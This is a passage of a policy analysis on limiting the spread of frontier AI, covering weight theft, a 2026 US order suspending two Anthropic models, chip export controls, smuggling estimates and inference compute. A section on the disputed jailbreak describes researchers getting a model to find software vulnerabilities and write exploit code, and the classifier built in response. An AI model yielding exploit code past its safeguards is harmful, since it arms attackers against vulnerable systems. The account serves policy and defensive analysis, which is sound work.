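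Most criminals and terrorists would gain little from stealing model weights, which is difficult and risky, when they could wait and download a comparable model for free. Theft becomes more worthwhile if nobody publishes an equivalent, either because governments restrict open weights or because open developers fail to catch up in the relevant skill. A successful policy against open release would therefore make weight security more important.

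A rival state has more reason to steal. A few months with the best hacking model could be valuable to an intelligence agency, and a state short of chips could use the ones it has to run the stolen model instead of training its own. It might also steal an unreleased model, which would give it a longer head start than the lag measured from public releases suggests.

A deliberate public leak would do the most damage to a nonproliferation policy, because it would give the weights to groups that could never have stolen them, whereas a spy would give them to one government. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop employees from leaking weights this way, but Anthropic's current standard does not cover employees with access to the systems that process its weights.

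## The June 2026 US order restricting access to two Anthropic models

A closed model runs on machines its developer controls, so a government can restrict it even after release by ordering the developer to cut off access. The United States first used export controls this way on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

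Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, routes certain cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

### A letter to one company

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic. Export lawyers call it an "is informed" letter, because the department informs one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule needs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress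 in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The licence requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule, but people on temporary work visas do. The rule can stop a chip company from showing restricted designs to an engineer on such a visa, and here it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's best models.

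The order's legal basis is doubtful. A customer who uses Fable 5 through an API sees its answers but not its weights or source code, so Anthropic may not have released any technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks that power now.

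The department might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct their source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the case was pending when the department withdrew the order a week later. A court might block a similar order in future.

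### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for giving a foreigner access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address can suggest which country a user is in, but it doesn't show the user's nationality.

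Business customers make the problem harder. If a New York bank builds Fable 5 into its programming tools, Anthropic can see that requests come from the bank's account but not whether an American employee or a foreign contractor typed them. Some requests come from software agents that act for several people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that could call the models and find out which foreign staff could use each one. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed that information from all its business customers, as well as proof of nationality from individual users. The identity checks it used against distillation covered only suspicious accounts.

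Nationality checks, even if they worked, would probably have stopped honest foreigners more reliably than spies. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter's stated concern was military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries. Chinese developers had already used false accounts and stolen logins to reach Claude, and an intelligence service could do the same with an American identity.

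Nationality may not have been the main concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. The outcome also fits this reading, because Anthropic got Fable 5 back by improving its safeguards for all users, not by learning to identify foreigners. This is indirect evidence of what officials intended.

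### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

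Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that if every developer had to recall models over such findings, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

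If those tests are right, the abilities that prompted the order were already available to anyone who could download and run Kimi K2.7. The tests do not show what a better jailbreak might have got out of Fable 5, and Anthropic doubts that any provider can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Outsiders cannot properly judge the government's side without those evaluations, but the published evidence for an emergency looks weak.

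Before the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

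Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have let the two sides settle the argument before a shutdown.

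### Access for approved organisations

The government relaxed the order for Mythos 5 before it did for Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

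A list of this kind is much easier to enforce than a nationality rule, because Anthropic has to identify only a limited number of organisations, and each can control which of its employees use the model. Anthropic had provided access to Mythos Preview this way since April. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

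| Restriction in 2026 | Who could use the model | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Organisations that Anthropic selected | No |
| Executive order, 2 June | The government, for up to 30 days before release, and possibly some trusted partners | No |
| Commerce Department letter, 12 June | Americans and permanent residents in law, nobody in practice | Yes |
| Exemption for Mythos 5, 26 June | Listed organisations, including their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign staff | Yes |
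| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 26 June | Partners approved by the government, with wider release planned within weeks | No, but the government asked for it |

People who are not on an approved list can still gain access, as the contractors with the stray API key did in April. Lists also exclude defenders who are too small or obscure to be chosen.

Developers probably accept the voluntary measures partly because the government has already imposed a compulsory one. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under the June executive order, Kessler answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic letter, although it said such reviews were not sustainable. But this pressure works only on developers under American jurisdiction.

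### Whether the order drove users to Chinese models

The day after the shutdown, Zhipu launched GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this "the market's reply" and say the timing was no coincidence. They also cite a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and one from the Japanese company Sakana.

Zhipu used the order in its marketing. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Zhipu's founder criticised the sudden loss of access to frontier models and timed the launch for 5:21 to match the time Anthropic received its letter. But Zhipu could not have developed a frontier-class model overnight, so the order changed the launch date at most.

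Zhipu may well have moved the launch forward. It launched the model on a Saturday, without benchmark results and with a company web page that did not load. At first only subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use the model. Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* reports that Zhipu announced that day that API access and the weights would come the following week. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that the weights were released on 16 June. There seems to be no public record of Zhipu's earlier plans, but it is more plausible that Zhipu changed the date by a few days than that it would not otherwise have released the model.

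The best available usage data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives each company's weekly share of the tokens that users sent. The table groups some companies together.

| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
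| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The post concludes that Zhipu took its share mainly from Anthropic. The figures fit that conclusion poorly, because the other Chinese companies lost 8.5 percentage points after the second week, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The combined share of the five Chinese companies fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. Zhipu's starting share of zero also looks wrong, since the post's daily figures for Zhipu's older model, GLM-5.1, imply a share between 1% and 2%.

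Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, while Zhipu's rose by about 1.8 trillion. Total traffic was growing, so if Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, its traffic in the fourth week would have been about 1 trillion tokens higher than it was. Even if all of that lost traffic had gone to Zhipu, it would explain little more than half of Zhipu's growth.

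The daily figures also suggest that the new model mattered more than the order. GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day before the shutdown. If users had switched to Zhipu because they had lost Fable 5, its traffic should have risen at once, but it fell to between 36 and 50 billion on each of the next three days. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights. However, the first two of those three days were a weekend, and OpenRouter would not have counted people who used GLM-5.2 through Zhipu's own subscription.

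GLM-5.2 also cost roughly a sixth as much to use as the leading closed American models, Chen and Soni reported for Reuters in July. Some experts told them that the order and the delay to GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. One analyst expected developers to use it for part of their work rather than abandon OpenAI or Anthropic.

Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter well before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a Chinese share of about 61%, but OpenRouter had already published that figure in February, as *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported. Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. By August, Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026).

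The order may have moved some users to Zhipu, but the data do not show a general shift from American to Chinese models. Over time, the order may also lead companies to keep open-weight models as backups, because they have now seen that a government can remove a closed model without warning. If more companies do this, a later shutdown would cut off less of their access to AI.

The US government can cut off access to a model hosted by an American developer within hours if it is willing to cut off Americans and allies too. To cut off only foreigners, it would need developers to have already verified their users' nationality, including that of the people using business accounts. Anthropic had no such system in June 2026, and the approved list that partly replaced the order did not need one because it allowed access for foreign employees.

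## Chips as a limit on training

A rival cut off from American models can still train its own. But to reach the frontier, it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make.

### Who makes AI chips

Chip production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. Foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, use these machines to produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies for Nvidia and most of its competitors.

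With ordinary memory, a fast logic die would be idle much of the time for lack of data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A factory then mounts the logic and memory on a densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI explains in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that a logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers increasingly join several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

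Server makers then build the chips into computers for data centres. Ownership of these computers is less concentrated than chip production, but Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. China has its own companies in most stages of the supply chain, but they are well behind.

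| Step | Main companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | No EUV machines of its own, probably until after 2030 |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, about two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC | Domestic factories with uncertain yields on large packages |
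| Data centres | Five American companies with 71% of computing power | About 10% of computing power |

This concentration makes control possible. The United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. Most advanced chip factories use that technology, so the United States can restrict China's supply by regulating a handful of companies. None of them could hide a factory or easily do without American suppliers. Finished chips are harder to control because they pass through distributors, server makers and cloud companies in many countries, and a server with eight of them fits in a crate.

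### The American rules

The United States decides whether to restrict a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | What the rule did | Test |
|---|---|---|
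| October 2022 | Required licences to send AI chips to China | TPP of at least 4,800, and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Closed a loophole for chips with slower links | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a TPP of 5.92 or more per square millimetre, plus a band of weaker chips |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM | Over 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
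| January 2025 | Made foundries check their customers | Advanced logic chips presumed restricted, unless shown to be exempt, for example by having under 30 billion transistors |
| January 2025 | Extended licensing to most of the world (the AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | The existing chip tests, plus the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20 | Memory or link speeds that match the H20's |
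| January 2026 | Allowed some sales to China, case by case | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| November 2026 | Restricted data centres that serve Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP, in total, for such companies |

Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just inside the limits. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, was as fast as an H100 but had slower links to other chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, stopped using link speed as a test, which ended H800 sales. Nvidia then offered the H20, with a total processing performance of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the weaker controls began.

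The H20 shows the weakness of a test based on arithmetic power. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 for running models. Chinese companies bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Chips that run models well also help with reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running the model.

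According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. In December, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting January rule could permit sales of up to a million chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product at half of what its maker ships to American customers and requires buyers to screen remote users.

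No licensed Nvidia H200 chips had shipped to China by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The United States required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

The November 2026 rule deals with those foreign operations. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres networked to work as one count together. The limit equals about 760 H100s. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, so it would take about five months on 760 chips. The rule also requires licences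 for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on, but it exempts many American-owned buyers.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

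Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave 700,000.

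The two estimates agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone (with a range of 20,000 to 800,000), and ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But these estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's model of the black market.

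Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged diversion. In the larger one, the US Justice Department charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having gone to China, though it also alleges that most of the servers went there. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for the equivalent of about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may be in China or elsewhere. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations, although one smaller case, over 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

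Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, most of them for institutions with government or defence ties. That number is small, but it comes from the Chinese government's own procurement records, which smugglers would presumably try to avoid.

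On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing its chips were being smuggled. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that such chips had reached China. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. The admission matters politically, but it does not help much in choosing between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million chips.

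### Rented chips and the Moonshot accusation

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026 because the Commerce Department did not treat remote use as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent.

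In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, a Blackwell chip that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He also accused it of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios called this a breach of export rules. Huang responded that America should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it, but his response does not settle whether Moonshot had the chips.

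The two parts of the accusation differ legally. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters already needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world. If Moonshot bought the servers, someone probably broke the law. If it only rented time on another company's machines in Thailand, the rental itself was probably legal in July. In either case, the word "likely" leaves open how much of Kimi K3's training took place on those chips.

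### What Chinese companies can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected output has the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

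Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to get. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11%.

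As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more. Without EUV, SMIC can print finer circuits only by exposing each layer of the chip repeatedly, which is slow and causes more defects. Huawei has compensated by using smaller dies, which are less likely to contain a defect, and by connecting more chips together. One of its systems links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This works, but it uses more chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

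The gap is smaller per dollar. If the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300 but less than a third of the arithmetic. It may therefore be reasonably competitive for running models but less so for training them.

There is little good evidence about which leading Chinese models were trained on Chinese chips. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The claim is plausible in terms of raw computing power, because even if each chip had only a quarter of an H100's speed, the cluster would match 12,500 H100s, about six times what DeepSeek used for V3.

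Getting so many chips to work together reliably is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Chinese chips can probably train a strong model today, but more slowly and at greater expense than Western chips.

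### Whether the controls worked

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's customs data imply that since 2022 about 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. Chinese developers complain of shortages, and Moonshot had to turn away subscribers after launching Kimi K3.

Even so, the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about three to seven months. The cost formula gives a longer delay for a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing budget, about 16 months if *a*, the yearly gain from better algorithms and data, is 3, and 9 months if *a* is 10. Distillation, copied methods and chips rented abroad probably explain some of the difference. The national totals count rented chips in the country where they are located. American companies also use much of their computing power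 to serve customers, so the two sides' largest training runs may differ by less than a factor of seven.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of escalating controls failed, since China narrowed the gap and built a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. They add that a country racing for the best models would not have turned down the H200. But the gap might have narrowed further without the controls. Chinese developers also trained many of their earlier models on chips they had bought legally, such as the H800, so the controls had less time to affect training than their dates suggest. And Beijing may have refused the H200 despite a real shortage, because it values independence from American suppliers more than a quick gain in computing power.

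No one can observe what China would have done without controls, but chip quantities give some idea. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have gained 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what Huawei will make. Even the million H200s that the January rule might allow would exceed Huawei's output for the year.

The effect on Huawei is uncertain. Supporters of chip sales hope that American competition would take customers from Huawei. Losing Nvidia as a competitor has given the company a protected market and more money to invest. But for now, Huawei's output is limited less by demand than by its supply of memory and manufacturing equipment, both of which the United States restricts.

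The controls have therefore probably reduced China's computing power severalfold but affected the quality of its best models much less. The restrictions on lithography and memory look the most effective, because China cannot build an industry by smuggling in a few parts. Without any controls, the lag in model scores would probably be shorter, though by how much is a guess. Chinese companies could also have run many more experiments and served many more customers.

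For keeping capabilities from terrorists, the controls may even have been counterproductive. A shortage of chips is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights.

### Tools for better enforcement

A location check would help the government notice when a chip leaves its declared site. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds proves that:

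distance ≤ 100 × t kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The check fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device in Singapore. It also cannot locate a chip that has stopped answering, although inspectors could use the silence to decide where to look.

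Much of the technology for tracking chips' location exists. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to help customers do this. An enforceable control would need a mechanism that owners could not switch off. It would also have to withstand a government's attempts to extract its keys, which is much harder. It would do little about older chips already in use unless their owners installed an update. No American rule seems to require location checks yet. Senators were considering a bill in November that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, Tang reports.

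Location checks would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a properly installed chip in Malaysia. The government depends on cloud companies to detect such rentals by checking their customers, which the November rule now legally requires many foreign data centres to do. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that operators must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

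These checks need no new technology, but they depend on accurate ownership records. C4ADS could not fully establish who owns Megaspeed, one of the largest buyers in the region. A developer could also split its work between unconnected data centres and stay under the limit at each, though this would make a single large training run difficult. The rule also appears not to cover chips in US data centres, since it applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which could close this gap, has passed the House but not the Senate.

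Hiring more inspectors is the measure that could take effect soonest. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as its duties grew. The paper also drafted a rule that would require companies to notify the government about AI chips. Inspections can work, as Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites suggests, but one visit does not show where the chips go afterwards. A broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site check by Nvidia, but Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled. Inspectors would have to return unannounced or combine their visits with location checks.

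### Whom a chip control can stop

Chips are easy for a terrorist group to get. At $2.74 an hour per chip, $1 million rents 250 H100s for about two months, far fewer than the November rule's limit. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the group can do about 5 × 10^23 operations in total, an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1. Training a specialised biological tool on the scale of AlphaFold would take less than a hundredth of the group's total. Money and skill limit such a group much more than export controls do, and a cloud company that checks its customers might be the only one able to notice the group.

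A small hostile state could probably smuggle enough chips to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which needed 2,048. Several alleged smuggling operations have moved more than that. A frontier run on 100,000 chips would be far harder to supply, because the state would need a long series of successful shipments, a very large source of electricity and a building that satellites could see. Chip controls are most effective against runs of this size, and they should become more effective as frontier runs grow.

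China has too many chips for controls to prevent a large training run. It had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a cluster of 100,000 would use only about 5% of them. Controls can still limit how many such runs Chinese companies attempt and how much computing power they have left for experiments and customers.

Export controls do not restrict American developers who train at home, and they let companies in allied countries, such as Mistral, buy the chips they need. If any of these developers published a dangerous model, limits on everyone else's chips would no longer matter much for training, because the model would already exist.

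## Computing power needed to run a model after its weights have spread

Downloaded or stolen weights can't be used until someone loads them onto suitable chips. A group with one server can run a few copies of a large model at once, while a company with a big data centre can run many thousands. Controlling large amounts of inference compute could therefore limit how much people do with a model that anyone can download.

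Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a reason this limit may matter more over time. Developers increasingly get better results by having a model do more computation on each request. If running costs far exceeded training costs, free weights would save a thief or a downloader relatively little. Ord concludes that weights would become "somewhat" less important. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the stronger suggestion that open-weight models could become much less valuable to their users.

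### Fitting a model into memory

Chips work slowly if they have to fetch weights from a disk, so operators normally keep the whole model in the chips' own memory:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits with about 600 gigabytes to spare. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is this size, and Nvidia's deployment guide *Kimi-K2.6* describes running it on such servers.

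The working memory mostly holds the model's record of the text it has processed in each session. For the larger Kimi K3, the record grows by about 27 kilobytes per token, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). An agent that has read and written 150,000 tokens therefore needs about 4 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small hosting company Umans, reports that sixteen B200 chips can hold roughly 150 sessions of that length.

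Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a free program for running models, lists eight B300 chips or sixteen B200s as the minimum needed to run it. At the $40,000 Epoch AI assumes for a B300, eight would cost $320,000. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a criminal gang or a medium-sized company could, and renting the chips avoids the large upfront payment.

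### How many agents a server can run

To generate a token, the chips have to read the relevant weights from memory. They can often use the same read for several sessions at once, so a busy server produces more text in total but generates each answer more slowly. In vLLM's test, sixteen chips running Kimi K3 for a single user generated 118 tokens a second, or about 7 per chip. In a large deployment, LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per chip, although that figure may include input tokens.

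Nvidia tested Kimi K2.6 on a workload typical of software agents. At each step, the model typically received 64,000 tokens, most of which it had already processed, and wrote 400. Four servers, each with eight H200 chips, together ran 48 sessions at about 56 tokens a second per session, or 12 sessions per server. Running 10,000 sessions at once would therefore take about 833 servers, or 6,667 chips.

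Newer chips and slower answers reduce that number. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* and *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* cover shorter requests, in which the model reads about 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

| Test | Speed of each session | Sessions per chip | Chips for 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, agents on H200s | 56 tokens a second | 1.5 | 6,667 |
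| Nvidia, agents on B200s | 56 tokens a second | 4 | 2,500 |
| SemiAnalysis, shorter requests on H200s | 31 tokens a second | 3.5 | 2,860 |
| SemiAnalysis, shorter requests on H200s | 24 tokens a second | 5.4 | 1,860 |

At the recent rental price of $2.74 an hour for the older H100, 6,667 chips would cost about $18,000 an hour, or $13 million a month. A single server would cost $22 an hour, or less than $2 an hour for each of its 12 sessions. The number of agents could be higher, because an agent waiting for a program to finish leaves the chips free for others.

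### One capable run or thousands of copies

The limit does little against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord gives the example of a person who wants to learn how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. If a model can help at all, it could do so in one long session, so a second server would add almost nothing.

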